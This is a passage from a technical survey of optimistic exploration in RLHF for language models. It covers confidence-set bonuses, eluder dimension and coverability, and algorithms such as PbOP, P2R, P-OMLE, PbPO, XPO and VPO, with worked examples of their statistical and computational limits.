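The bound may be far too pessimistic, because the proof depends on the determinant of V rather than on d itself. If responses differ mainly in a few hundred directions, the determinant grows about as slowly as it would with a few hundred features. Finding out how many directions matter requires examining the network's features on actual responses, because the number can't be inferred from the network's size.

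The size of the matrix is therefore both a statistical and a computational obstacle for a whole network, though it poses little computational difficulty for the last layer.

### Finding the response with the largest bonus

A bonus is of little use if the learner has to compute it for 10^470 responses, even if each computation takes only a microsecond. Building the response one token at a time doesn't solve this problem in general, because the width isn't a sum of per-token terms. For the same reason, finding the pair of policies with the largest width is NP-hard.

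Foster and colleagues note a computational problem with earlier methods for deliberate exploration in language models. Some go through every possible response. The others minimise a non-convex loss, which nobody has shown how to do efficiently even in the simplest settings.

They also prove that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Their learner can draw responses from the model but has no other way to find good ones. Let C be the largest value of π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the coverage of the optimal policy. In the worst case, any such learner needs a number of draws on the order of at least

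min{ C, exp(r_max/β) }.

This holds even if the learner can also sample from every other policy in the class. If coverage is as poor as in the two-response example at β = 0.01, the bound is about 268,000 draws. Search is therefore a computational obstacle, because poor coverage forces the learner to make many draws even though an optimistic learner still needs few labels.

The same paper's SpannerSampling algorithm comes close to this limit. It uses extra sampling from the reference model to narrow the search, and its running time and number of draws are polynomial in C and the number of labels. Like the linear methods, it assumes fixed, known features.

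Another option is to maximise the bonus over a limited batch of sampled responses, as Tuyls and colleagues do. This takes less computation because the search becomes a short loop, but the learner can choose only from the responses in the batch. A response with a probability of 1 in 268,000 has a 0.4% chance of appearing among 1,000 candidates. If it appears, a good bonus can identify it, whereas a learner that labelled two candidates at random would almost certainly miss it.

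Whether 268,000 draws are too many depends on how much a label costs. At 100 tokens per response, the draws total about 27 million tokens. That many may be worth generating for one hard problem with an expert annotator, but hardly for every prompt in a chatbot's training set. At C = 10^30, no budget would cover the draws required.

### Passing a bonus back through the steps

LSVI-UCB can pass its bonus back through the steps of a linear MDP. It fails under linear Bellman completeness, a weaker condition that covers only linear action values.

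Golowich and Moitra give an example with one feature and two steps. The first step has two actions, both with feature value 1. One leads to a state whose actions have feature values 1 and −1. The other leads, with equal probability, to a state whose actions have feature values 2 and 0 or to one whose actions have feature values −2 and 0.

For a linear value w · φ, the best action after the first choice is worth |w|. After the second choice, the best action is worth 2|w| in one of the two possible states and 0 in the other, which averages to |w|. The two first-step actions have the same feature and the same value, so a linear function can fit both. With V = 1, the elliptical bonus is |φ|, and the largest bonus is 1 after the first choice and 2 after the second. No function of the feature alone can give the two first-step actions these different values.

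Capping the values causes the same problem, even with deterministic transitions. In a second example, two first-step actions have features 1 and 2 and lead to states where the best actions are worth 2 and 4, so the values are proportional to the features. LSVI-UCB caps every value at the horizon, here H = 2, so both values become 2, and no single multiple of the feature equals 2 for both actions.

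Removing the cap does not solve the problem, because the bonus at each step has to cover the error in estimating all later bonuses. Golowich and Moitra show that its scale must then exceed the sum of the later scales times a factor that depends on d. Even if that factor were 1, the scale would double at nearly every step and reach about 3 × 10^29 after 100 steps. Their repaired bonus preserves linearity and a form of capping, which causes its exponential dependence on the number of actions.

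The obstacle is computation, not the labels themselves. Under global optimism, a learner instead chooses the most favourable value function that fits the data at all steps at once. This needs only a polynomial number of samples under linear Bellman completeness, but it requires solving a non-convex optimisation problem for which no efficient method is known.

Recent work has removed it for deterministic transitions, such as those in text generation. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) adds random noise to the estimated values only in directions where there are no data. With deterministic transitions, the estimates are already accurate in the other directions. The algorithm still needs a procedure that maximises linear functions over the features of all states and actions.

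*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) drops this requirement. Its algorithm goes through the steps in order and builds a small set of policies whose features span all the directions that can occur at each step. It then uses data from these policies to estimate the rewards and plan. At each state it only has to find the action that maximizes a linear function, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it can try them all. But the algorithm needs a known feature map under which text generation is linear Bellman complete, and nobody has one.

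The problem disappears if the learner treats a whole response as one action, because there is then no later step whose bonus a regression must reproduce. Foster and colleagues mention that, for text, this contextual-bandit view requires no additional labels.

Treating a whole response as a single action can require more computation, though, and Foster and colleagues show how much the token-level view might reduce it. If the optimal values, including the KL penalty, are linear in known features, and the learner can restart from any unfinished text it has already reached, then its running time depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. When the optimal policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as π_ref does, the coverage factor is 2 for single tokens, compared with about 10^30 for whole responses. But this result requires an assumption about the value of every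 unfinished text, which is harder to justify than one about the reward of finished texts.

### What is impossible, expensive or unproven

| Requirement | Kind of obstacle | Status when a response is one action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from counts of exact responses | Statistical | Impossible for long, varied responses |
| Fixed features in which reward is linear | Statistical | Unproven; may hold approximately if training moves the features little |
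| Exact width for a neural network | Computational | No efficient method known |
| Matrix for the last layer's features | Slight | Cheap to store and update |
| Matrix for all the weights | Both | Out of reach in full, expensive with shortcuts |
| Search over all responses | Computational | Impossible in the worst case if coverage is very poor, otherwise expensive |
| Bonuses that pass through earlier steps | Computational | Does not arise |

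Xie and colleagues are therefore right that the guarantees don't transfer, but a developer can still use the bonus formula by taking features from the network, keeping a small matrix, and ranking a batch of sampled responses by their widths. These widths may still be useful, although no theorem ensures that they are large enough.

The same is true of other ways to estimate a network's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares its own method with many of them, including ensembles of separately trained networks, repeated runs with randomly disabled neurons, and a probability distribution over only the last layer's weights. The main test measures each method's accuracy on the half of a test set where its estimated uncertainty is lowest. This is a sensible way to find out which scores to trust, but optimism depends on the estimates being right where uncertainty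 is high, on unfamiliar responses that may be better than their predicted scores.

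## Does the theory for general reward classes give an algorithm that can be run?

Three papers on preference feedback prove guarantees for arbitrary classes of reward functions, including neural networks. All three replace the ellipsoid used in linear methods with a confidence set of arbitrary shape. Xie and colleagues accept the guarantees but consider the algorithms computationally inefficient and infeasible to implement faithfully.

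### Optimism without linearity

Let F be the class of candidate reward functions and f̂ the one that fits the labels best. The learner keeps every function whose predictions on past responses stay close to those of f̂:

{ f ∈ F : Σ ( f(yᵢ) − f̂(yᵢ) )² ≤ γ_t² },

leaving out the prompts to shorten the formula. The width of a response y is the largest value of f(y) − g(y) for two functions f and g in this set, and its optimistic reward is the largest f(y). If the set contains the true reward, the response with the highest optimistic reward falls short of the best one by at most its own width, by the same argument as for counts. For comparisons, a pair of responses takes the place of y, and f predicts a win probability or a reward gap.

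The radius has to be large enough to keep the true function in the set. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses γ_t² = 8 · log(2TM/δ), where M is roughly the number of distinguishable functions in the class. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(1.28 × 10^11) possible settings. If M is anywhere near that number, γ_t² is about 7 × 10^11. Two win probabilities never differ by more than 1, so each comparison adds at most 1 to the sum, and the learner would need about 700 billion comparisons to rule out a single network. A far smaller radius may work in practice, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

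### The eluder dimension

A guarantee also needs a limit on how often the chosen response can have a large width. The elliptical potential lemma gives this limit for linear rewards. For general classes, theorists use the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013.

A response y is ε-independent of the responses y₁, …, yₙ if two functions f and g in the class nearly agree on all of them, with Σ (f(yᵢ) − g(yᵢ))² ≤ ε², but differ by more than ε on y. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every response is ε′-independent of the ones before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

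For example, rewards could have the form θx, with one feature x between 0 and 1. If two such functions have values of θ that differ by Δ, their squared differences on past responses add up to Δ² · Σxᵢ². A new response is then independent only if its x² exceeds Σxᵢ². Each independent response therefore more than doubles the sum, so the sequence soon reaches the limit of x = 1. A smaller ε lets the sequence start from a smaller x, so the dimension contains a logarithm of 1/ε.

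| Class of functions | Eluder dimension at scale ε |
|---|---|
| Any function on N responses | at most N |
| Linear in d known features | at most about d · log(1/ε) |
| Quadratic in d known features | at most about d² · log(1/ε) |
| A fixed increasing curve applied to a linear function | at most about d · r² · log(1/ε) |
| Network with one ReLU layer and d inputs | at least about (1/ε)^(d−1) |

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) derives the first two bounds. In the fourth row, r is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest. For Bradley–Terry win probabilities, r is κ/4, so with reward gaps of up to 5, the factor r² is about 1,400. *Eluder dimension* (2026) proves a lower bound for a related version of the dimension that also involves a ratio of slopes, so some dependence on the slope is unavoidable there.

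With numerical rewards, an optimistic learner's regret is at most about √(d_E · log M · T), where d_E is the eluder dimension. For linear rewards, d_E and log M are both about d, which gives the familiar d√T bound.

At the other extreme, suppose one of N responses has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. The class contains N functions, one for each location of the good response. The functions for locations k and N agree on responses 1 to k − 1, where both are zero, and differ by 1 on response k. Each of the responses 1 to N − 1 is therefore independent of its predecessors, and the eluder dimension is N − 1. This matches the real difficulty, because trying a bad response eliminates only one location, so any learner needs about N/2 tries on average. With 10^470 responses, no learner could find the good one, even though log M is only about 1,082.

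### What a single neuron can do

Problems of this kind occur with neural networks. One example is a single neuron that takes a vector φ of length 1, with d features describing a response, and outputs the reward max(0, θᵀφ − ½), where θ also has length 1. The reward is positive only when φ is less than 60 degrees from θ. With 100 features, more than a million directions can all be at least 60 degrees apart, and with 512 features, more than 10^31 can. Any one of these directions could be the only one with a positive reward, so the eluder dimension is at least the number of directions minus one.

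Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the eluder dimension of one-layer networks has no polynomial bound. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves this independently. The growth rate in the table comes from *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which points out that this rate makes the usual regret bound useless. At the scale ε = 1/T, √(d_E · T) becomes T^(d/2), which is already as large as T when the network has two inputs (d = 2).

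For some networks the problem itself is this hard. Dong and colleagues show that any algorithm can need exponentially many samples to find the best action, even with one hidden layer and noiseless rewards. But Foster and Rakhlin point out that the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic. Their example is a single ReLU neuron in a generalised linear model, where the dimension is exponential but a different algorithm does better. Such a neuron has no offset like the ½ above, so it is active for half of all directions, and a learner soon finds a region where the reward is positive and linear.

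Optimism can also make an easy problem hard. Suppose the true reward is linear, but the class also allows a linear function plus one neuron with a narrow peak. Following the best linear fit would work well, but an optimistic learner keeps trying new directions because it can't rule out a peak in any direction it hasn't tried. Dong and colleagues prove that optimistic algorithms can need exponentially many samples for two-layer networks even when the true reward is linear.

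Their algorithm, ViOlin, does not use optimism. It trains a reward model to predict the true reward's value, gradient and curvature, and maximises the fitted reward. For deterministic problems, it provably reaches an approximate local maximum, a policy that small changes barely improve. This guarantee is weak when good responses are rare. In the two-response example at β = 0.01, π_ref is already nearly a local maximum, because the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the good response is proportional to that response's probability, which is 1 in 268,000.

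The bounds rule out a useful guarantee from the architecture alone. They allow any setting of the weights and any sequence of inputs, so they don't show that a learner would mispredict a trained reward model exponentially often. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and may reach only a small part of the class, and the inputs are responses from a language model. A proof of a useful guarantee would have to restrict the functions that training can reach, as the linear approximation to a network does.

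### Choosing comparisons by their width

Chen and colleagues extend the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues to general classes. Their version, PbOP, doesn't need a reward or the Bradley–Terry model. It uses least squares to fit a function P̂(y, y′) for the probability that y beats y′, then computes the width w(y, y′) of the confidence set around P̂. It keeps a policy if the average of P̂ + w against every other policy is at least ½. It then compares the two remaining policies whose responses have the largest average width.

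When the transitions are known, the regret, measured in win probability, is again at most about √(d_E · log M · T). In the linear case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For a language model, nobody can carry out the search for the widest pair of surviving policies. Finding the width of one pair of responses already requires a search over two networks, and the algorithm has to average these widths over the responses of every policy and its rivals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PbOP is computationally inefficient.

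*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) separates the choice of responses from the decision to ask a person. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses and requests a reward for each one. An interface called P2R then checks whether all reward functions in the confidence set give the same difference in reward, up to a small tolerance, between the response and a fixed baseline response. If they do, P2R returns that difference without human labels. Otherwise, annotators compare the response with the baseline many times, and P2R converts the win rate into a reward.

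The total number of labels is about d_E²κ²/ε², where ε is the reward error that the reinforcement learning algorithm tolerates. This number doesn't grow with the number of responses sampled. However, each query repeats one comparison about d_E · log(d_E/δ) · κ²/ε² times. With an eluder dimension d_E of 10, reward gaps of at most 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, each query needs roughly 140,000 labels for the same two responses. These labels must also be independent, but a person who sees the same pair twice will probably give the same answer.

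P2R needs only one agreement check per sampled response, which takes far less computation than PbOP's search over policies. But the check still requires finding the largest disagreement between two networks that fit the data, which can't be computed exactly for a language model. P2R also leaves exploration to the algorithm that runs on top of it. For tabular problems, that algorithm can be a version of UCB-VI, and the whole procedure is efficient. For text, the developer would first need an efficient exploration algorithm that works with numerical rewards.

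### A bonus for every step

The 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues gives F-LSVI, an algorithm for numerical rewards. Like LSVI-UCB, it works backwards through the steps, but it fits a function from an arbitrary class and uses the width as the bonus.

As in LSVI-UCB, the confidence set has to be valid for every bonus function that could arise, and a bonus computed from all past data would be too complicated for that. F-LSVI therefore computes the width from a small sample of past data, favouring points with high sensitivity. A point's sensitivity is the largest share of Σ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² that it can account for under any two functions f and g. The sample contains about d_E · log M distinct points. For linear functions, the regret is about √d times that of LSVI-UCB.

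Wang and colleagues describe F-LSVI as computationally efficient, provided the learner can solve three problems:

- fitting a function by least squares,
- finding the width of a state–action pair,
- deciding whether a pair is ε-independent of past data, which the learner needs for the sensitivities.

Ordinary training approximately solves the first problem. The other two are searches over pairs of networks.

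The theorem also assumes completeness, which means that for every function V of the next state with values between 0 and H, the class contains the function r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′). The paper suggests that a sufficiently expressive class, such as deep networks, satisfies this approximately. For text, however, this assumption makes the bound no better than a tabular one. Each combination of an unfinished text and a next token leads to a different longer text, and V can take any value on each of these texts independently. A complete class must therefore contain essentially every function on texts, so its eluder dimension is the number of possible texts. If a whole response is a single action, completeness only requires the class to contain the true reward, but the learner still has to compute the width.

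### Local bonuses and global optimism

PbOP and F-LSVI use local bonuses: they evaluate each response, pair or state using the reward function most favourable to it. Under global optimism, the learner uses one function for everything, choosing the function in the confidence set whose best policy has the highest value. It then follows that policy.

Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, each with one known response worth 0 and one uncertain response. The confidence set holds two reward functions: f gives the uncertain response a reward of 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and g does the reverse. Local bonuses give an optimistic value of 1 on both prompts, although no function in the set does. Global optimism has to use the same function for both prompts, so its optimistic average is ½. It also replaces a separate search for every response with a single search per round, but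 that search is over reward functions and policies together.

Wang and colleagues use global optimism in their second algorithm, P-OMLE. It keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood on past comparisons is within a fixed margin of the best. It then chooses a policy π and one of the kept reward functions r to maximise π's average reward under r minus r(y₀), where y₀ is a fixed baseline response. Subtracting r(y₀) cancels any constant added to all rewards, which comparisons can't detect. Annotators then compare a response from π with y₀.

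With known transitions, the regret of P-OMLE is at most about r_max · κ · √(d_E · log M · T), so the number of labels grows linearly with the eluder dimension instead of quadratically as in P2R. However, the joint maximisation step can't be carried out for a language model. It means training a reward model so that its highest-scoring response scores as high as possible while the model still fits all the comparisons. Any change to the reward model can change which response scores highest, and finding that response is already a hard search.

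*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye and colleagues, 2024) does not assume a reward function. It treats training as a game between two policies, where each policy's objective is to win comparisons, with a KL penalty for moving away from π_ref. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. During online training, the main policy learns this equilibrium, and a second policy, the enhancer, supplies opponents that help the main policy learn.

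Ye and colleagues prove that the online method is sample-efficient under an exploration condition. Their offline guarantee bounds the shortfall by 4 · √(2C · log(M/δ)/n) for n comparisons, where C measures how poorly the data cover the equilibrium policy and competing policies. Both methods rely on a Nash oracle, a procedure that returns the exact equilibrium for any candidate preference function. No such procedure exists for language models, so the experiments approximate it. The offline version must also find the least favourable preference function in the confidence set for each policy, which requires another search over networks.

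*On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (2018), by Dann and colleagues, proves that global optimism can be intractable even in tabular MDPs, a much simpler setting. OLIVE, an optimistic algorithm for general function classes, picks the value function with the highest starting value among those whose predictions at successive steps are consistent on past data. The paper shows that this choice is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, OLIVE cannot be run with a polynomial number of calls to standard routines for classification, least squares and linear programming.

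The theorem concerns a particular algorithm and doesn't show that the underlying problem is hard, since UCB-VI solves tabular MDPs efficiently with local bonuses. It also doesn't apply directly when each whole response is treated as a single action, because there are no successive steps to keep consistent. In that setting, the difficulty comes from the neural network and the number of possible responses. XPO, by Xie and colleagues, avoids the explicit search by expressing global optimism as an extra term in the DPO loss.

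### Other measures of difficulty

The eluder dimension counts surprises on any input, however unlikely a policy is to produce it. Coverability depends on what the candidate policies actually do:

C_cov = min over distributions μ of max over policies π and responses y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

C_cov is the concentrability coefficient with the best possible distribution μ in place of π_ref. For a single prompt, the best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability any policy in the class gives it, so C_cov is the sum of these highest probabilities over all responses. If the class contains N policies, C_cov is at most N, no matter how many responses there are, and it equals N if each policy always returns a different response.

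The difference from coverage by π_ref can be very large. Ye and colleagues cite early RLHF runs in which the average ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the initial model's was more than e^25, or about 7 × 10^10. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two sizes of Google's Gemma model.

But coverability is small only for a restricted class of policies. Developers can train a language model to return almost any chosen text with near certainty. If the class includes all settings of the weights, then for nearly every response some policy gives it probability close to 1, and C_cov is close to the number of responses. Limiting the class to policies that are optimal for some reward between 0 and 1 reduces C_cov to at most e^(1/β), the same bound as for coverage by π_ref. Xie and colleagues expect much smaller values when the candidate policies are similar to one another, though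 this similarity is an assumption about the class.

Their most general guarantee uses the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC). Let e_t(y) be the error that the learner's reward estimate in round t makes on response y, relative to a comparison response and scaled to be at most about 1. The SEC is the largest possible value of

Σ_t ( E_(π_t)[ e_t ] )² / max{ 1, Σ_(i<t) E_(π_i)[ e_t² ] }

over all sequences of policies and their reward estimates. The numerator is the squared average error on the current policy's responses, and the denominator adds up what the same estimate gets wrong on earlier policies' responses. A term is large only if an estimate that fits past data is badly wrong about the new policy. In the linear case, the elliptical potential lemma limits the sum to about d · log T.

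Because the numerator is an average, rare errors add little to the sum. An error of 1 on a response that the policy returns once in a million draws adds at most 10^(−12), but it could count as a full surprise in the eluder dimension. Coverability and the SEC therefore allow guarantees for some classes with very large eluder dimensions. They measure how many labels an optimistic learner needs, but they don't make its optimisation problem easier.

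### A confidence set for a language model's rewards

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, trains language models with PbPO, a method based on a confidence set of reward functions. An enhancer policy ρ_t maximises the linear width of its features relative to the previous main policy π_(t−1), and annotators compare responses from the two policies. The new main policy π_t then maximises its improvement over π_(t−1) under the least favourable reward function in the confidence set.

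So the main policy is pessimistic, and all the deliberate exploration comes from the enhancer. This is enough for a regret bound in the linear case. Write w for the width of a pair of policies and J for the average true reward, without a KL penalty. Then

J(π⋆) − J(π_t) ≤ 2γ_t · w(π⋆, π_(t−1)) ≤ 2γ_t · w(ρ_t, π_(t−1)).

The first inequality holds because the algorithm could have chosen π⋆ instead of π_t, and the worst-case improvement of π⋆ is at most 2γ_t · w(π⋆, π_(t−1)) below its true improvement. The second holds because the enhancer has the largest width of all policies. The annotators compare this widest pair, so the elliptical potential lemma applies and the regret, which counts only the main policy's losses, is about κd√T.

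The theory assumes fixed features, and the experiments respect this: the reward model is a frozen LLaMA2-7B or Qwen2-7B network with a trainable linear output layer. The matrix V is therefore easy to compute and doesn't go out of date. Two other parts are approximations:

- **The enhancer.** Maximising the width over all policies is NP-hard in general, so training can find only some policy with a fairly large width.
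- **The confidence set.** Jia replaces the limit on the log-likelihood with a penalty. The reward model minimises the main policy's estimated improvement minus c times the log-likelihood, where c is a fixed number, and gradient steps alternate between policy and reward model.

The penalty doesn't reproduce a confidence set of known radius. For a linear reward near the best fit, it moves the parameters about w/c from the estimate, measured in the same units as γ_t. This distance shrinks as the width falls, while the radius in the theorem grows slowly with the data. Jia tried several values of c and found that 0.04 and 0.1 worked about equally well, but the reward model failed to learn with c = 0.

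The main runs lasted 300 rounds with batches of 32, or about 9,600 comparisons, and GPT-4 supplied the labels. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 features, so the regret bound would need at least 270 million comparisons to become informative, even at the smallest possible κ of 4. Average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks still rose from 48.4% to 57.1% for LLaMA2-7B, while Online DPO reached 50.8%. For Qwen2-7B, it rose from 63.6% to 71.8%, while Online DPO reached 67.2%. Jia describes the Online DPO baseline as similar to self-rewarding training, in which a model judges its own responses, so part of the gap may come from the quality of the labels.

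Jia also removed each half of the method in turn. Removing the enhancer lowered LLaMA2-7B's final accuracy. Replacing the pessimistic step with ordinary reward fitting and policy training lowered it considerably more. Most of the gain over the weaker variants therefore seems to come from pessimism about the reward model, with a smaller contribution from exploration.

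## How can optimism be written into a language model's training loss?

In May 2024, three groups independently proposed ways to be optimistic without measuring uncertainty, each by adding one term to the DPO loss. Xie and colleagues introduced XPO (Exploratory Preference Optimization), Cen and colleagues VPO (Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization), and Zhang, Yu and colleagues SELM (*Self-Exploring Language Models*).

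The idea behind the term is easiest to see with an explicit reward function. Let J⋆(r) be the highest value of J that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. Maximum likelihood picks the reward function with the lowest loss L(r). The optimistic version minimises

L(r) − α · J⋆(r),

where α is the optimism weight. Suppose two reward functions fit the labels equally well, and one of them gives a high reward to a response that no annotator has seen. That one has the higher J⋆, so the learner adopts it and starts returning the response. If the response is bad, it loses comparisons, L(r) rises, and the learner eventually drops the reward function. Cen and colleagues trace this approach to a 1982 paper by Kumar and Becker on controlling systems whose behaviour is partly unknown.

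This is a softer form of global optimism than P-OMLE's, which rules out every reward function whose log-likelihood is too low. Here there is no cut-off, and an increase of 1/α in a reward function's J⋆ offsets a loss of one unit of log-likelihood.

The learner no longer needs a confidence set. With a KL penalty, it also doesn't need to search for the best policy under every candidate reward to compute J⋆(r), because the policy's own probabilities determine J⋆.

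### The value that a policy implies

Every policy π is the optimal policy for some reward function r, which is unique up to a shift for each prompt. Write V(x) for the best achievable value of J on prompt x under that reward, which is β log Z(x). The formula behind DPO then becomes

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x).

V(x) is the same for every response, so the equation still holds after averaging over responses from any source. Averaging over responses from π_ref and rearranging gives

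V(x) − E_ref[ r(x, y) ] = −β · E_ref[ log π(y|x) ] + β · E_ref[ log π_ref(y|x) ].

The left-hand side is the amount by which the best policy would improve on the reference model's average reward. On the right, only the first term depends on π. The lower the log-probabilities that π gives to the reference model's responses, the larger the improvement it implies. (The right-hand side is also β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), the shortfall that π_ref would have if π were optimal.)

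XPO estimates this average from the reference responses ỹ₁, …, ỹ_t that it has drawn so far. After t rounds, it minimises

L_DPO(π) + α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ).

Xie and colleagues describe this as a one-line change to Online DPO. The added term does not measure how much data there is about a response, so past labels affect the policy only through the DPO loss.

To see the direction of the term's effect, suppose β = 0.1 and π_ref returns a common response 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time.

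| Probability of the rare response under π | E_ref[ log π ] | Implied reward advantage of the rare response | Implied improvement over π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.001 |
| 1% (same as π_ref) | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 99% | −4.56 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

Minimising the term moves the policy towards the bottom row, where the rare response is far better than the common one. Making the rare response even rarer also lowers the term, but only slightly, because the reference model already returns the common response nearly every time.

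### How large the optimism weight can be

In the earlier example where Online DPO gets stuck, the two candidate policies tie on the DPO loss because the annotator keeps comparing the bad response with itself. XPO's term breaks the tie because, at β = 0.01, the log-probability of the bad response is almost 0 under π_ref and about −37.5 under the optimal policy. Any positive α therefore selects the optimal policy after one round, while Online DPO has about a 37% chance of still being stuck after 134,000 rounds.

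But the same preference for the rare response would exist even if it were no better than the common one. Suppose both responses are worth ½. The policy that nearly always returns the rare response then gains no reward over π_ref and incurs a KL penalty of 0.125 per round. Each comparison of the two responses raises this policy's DPO loss by 0.031 more than that of π_ref, on average, but each reference response lowers its total loss by 37.5α. The learner switches to this policy whenever its total loss is lower than that of π_ref, which in the long run happens in a fraction 37.5α/0.031 ≈ 1,200α of rounds.

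With α = 0.0001, the learner would therefore waste 12% of its rounds, however long training lasted. With α above 0.0008, it would never abandon the false lead. For the average loss to approach zero, α must shrink as the number of rounds grows, and Xie and colleagues set it in proportion to β/√T.

### Why one response comes from the reference model

XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from π_ref, whereas Online DPO takes both from the current policy. The reason appears in an exact formula that Xie and colleagues prove for the shortfall of any policy π:

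J(π⋆) − J(π) = (true improvement − implied improvement) + (overestimated reward gap).

The true improvement is how far π⋆ raises J above the reference model's average reward, and the implied improvement is the corresponding figure for π. The last part is the average error in the reward gap between a response from π and a response from π_ref. For the false lead, the true improvement is 0, the implied improvement is 0.375, and the policy overestimates the gap by 0.5, so the loss is 0 − 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.125.

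The added term in the loss controls the first part. If π implied much less improvement than π⋆ and fitted the labels no better, π⋆ would have a lower loss and the learner would have chosen it. The remaining part is the error in the reward gap, and comparing a response from π with one from π_ref gives direct evidence about this gap.

If both responses came from the current policy, the learner might never discover its mistake. Once it had wrongly settled on the rare response, it would compare that response with itself in practically every round. Xie and colleagues note that sampling this way can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if π_ref has good coverage.

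A fixed opponent also becomes less useful once the policy is much better than π_ref, because the policy then wins nearly every comparison and the labels give little information about which of two good policies is better. The guarantee also holds with some other opponents, including one chosen at random from all past policies. In that version, the added term lowers the probability of responses from the past policies instead of those from π_ref.

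### What XPO's theorem says

The theorem uses the Bradley–Terry model with total rewards between 0 and R_max. It also makes three assumptions about the policies and the decision process:

1. Realisability: the class Π of candidate policies contains the optimal policy π⋆.
2. Bounded log-ratios: β · |log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )| is at most V_max for every candidate policy and every response.
3. Deterministic transitions: only the starting state is random.

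With a suitable α, the best of the policies that XPO produces then has a shortfall of at most about

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C_cov is the coverability of the class.

The third assumption is needed because the proof treats a response as a sequence of tokens. Let V⋆(s) be the best achievable value from an unfinished text s, and Q⋆(s, a) the value after adding the token a. The optimal policy satisfies

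β log( π⋆(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s).

In text generation, adding a token a to the text s always leads to the same next text s′, so Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + V⋆(s′). Summing Q⋆ − V⋆ over the tokens of a response therefore cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus V⋆(x), which is the identity used above. With random transitions, the values would not cancel, because Q⋆ would contain an average over several next states while an actual trajectory visits only one of them. Xie and colleagues think the DPO loss is unsuitable for problems with random transitions without further changes.

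The bound has no factor of exp(1/β). In the two-response example, C_cov is at most 2, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee where passive exploration fails. But coverability can be enormous for a class as flexible as a whole language model. The bound also contains log|Π|, which is about 9 × 10^10 if Π includes every setting of 8 billion 16-bit weights.

The factor e^(2R_max) grows quickly too, from 7.4 when R_max = 1 to about 22,000 when R_max = 5. Since the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√T, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor, which is about 55 in the first case and 490 million in the second. Xie and colleagues regard an exponential dependence on the reward range as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model. It may still be possible to reduce the exponent, since for linear rewards the randomised algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues has a regret proportional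 to √κ, which grows only like e^(R_max/2).

For linear MDPs with deterministic transitions, a more general version of the theorem gives an average shortfall of about d/√T, ignoring factors that depend on the reward range. This adds up to d√T over T rounds, the same dependence on d and T as the elliptical bonus, although XPO never computes a width or stores the matrix V. For tabular problems, the shortfall is about SA · √(H/T). Methods that count visits do better, with regret that grows like √(SA) instead of SA.

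### The loss is harder to minimise when β is small

The theorem assumes that the learner minimizes the loss exactly in every round. How hard this is depends on β, even for policies with known features, of the form π_ref · exp(φᵀθ/β) / Z. In the DPO loss, Z cancels and the loss is convex in θ, so gradient descent can find the minimum. The added term contains the log-probabilities of single responses, so Z does not cancel, and the term is concave. Its curvature is α/β² times the variance of the features under π. The theorem sets α proportional to β, so the curvature grows like 1/β as β shrinks.

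XPO's loss is convex when β is larger than roughly R_max. As β approaches zero, for a suitable α, the loss becomes the standard form of global optimism, which is intractable in general. Xie and colleagues therefore expect the loss to become harder to minimise as β shrinks, which is also where deliberate exploration matters most. XPO still has an advantage over earlier versions of global optimism because its loss is differentiable and has no constraints, so developers can at least run gradient descent on it.

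The two-response example shows how slow this can be. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of the good response. At β = 0.01, the good response starts with a probability of 1 in 268,000. A small increase in its log-odds lowers the log-probability of the bad response by only 1/268,000 of that increase. With one reference response and both α and the step size set to 1, plain gradient descent on the added term would need about 268,000 steps to make the good response common. These steps use no labels, but there are about as many of them as the draws needed to find the good response by sampling. An optimiser that rescales small gradients would be faster in this one-parameter problem.

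### How VPO fixes the free constant

Cen and colleagues start directly from L(r) − α · J⋆(r), which has no minimum. Adding a constant to every reward raises J⋆(r) but leaves L(r) unchanged, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward.

They remove this freedom with a calibration constraint: the average reward of responses from a fixed calibration policy π_cal must be zero. Averaging the earlier identity over π_cal instead of π_ref then gives

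J⋆(r) = −β · E_cal[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

After dropping a constant, VPO minimises

L_DPO(π) + αβ · E_cal[ log π(y|x) ].

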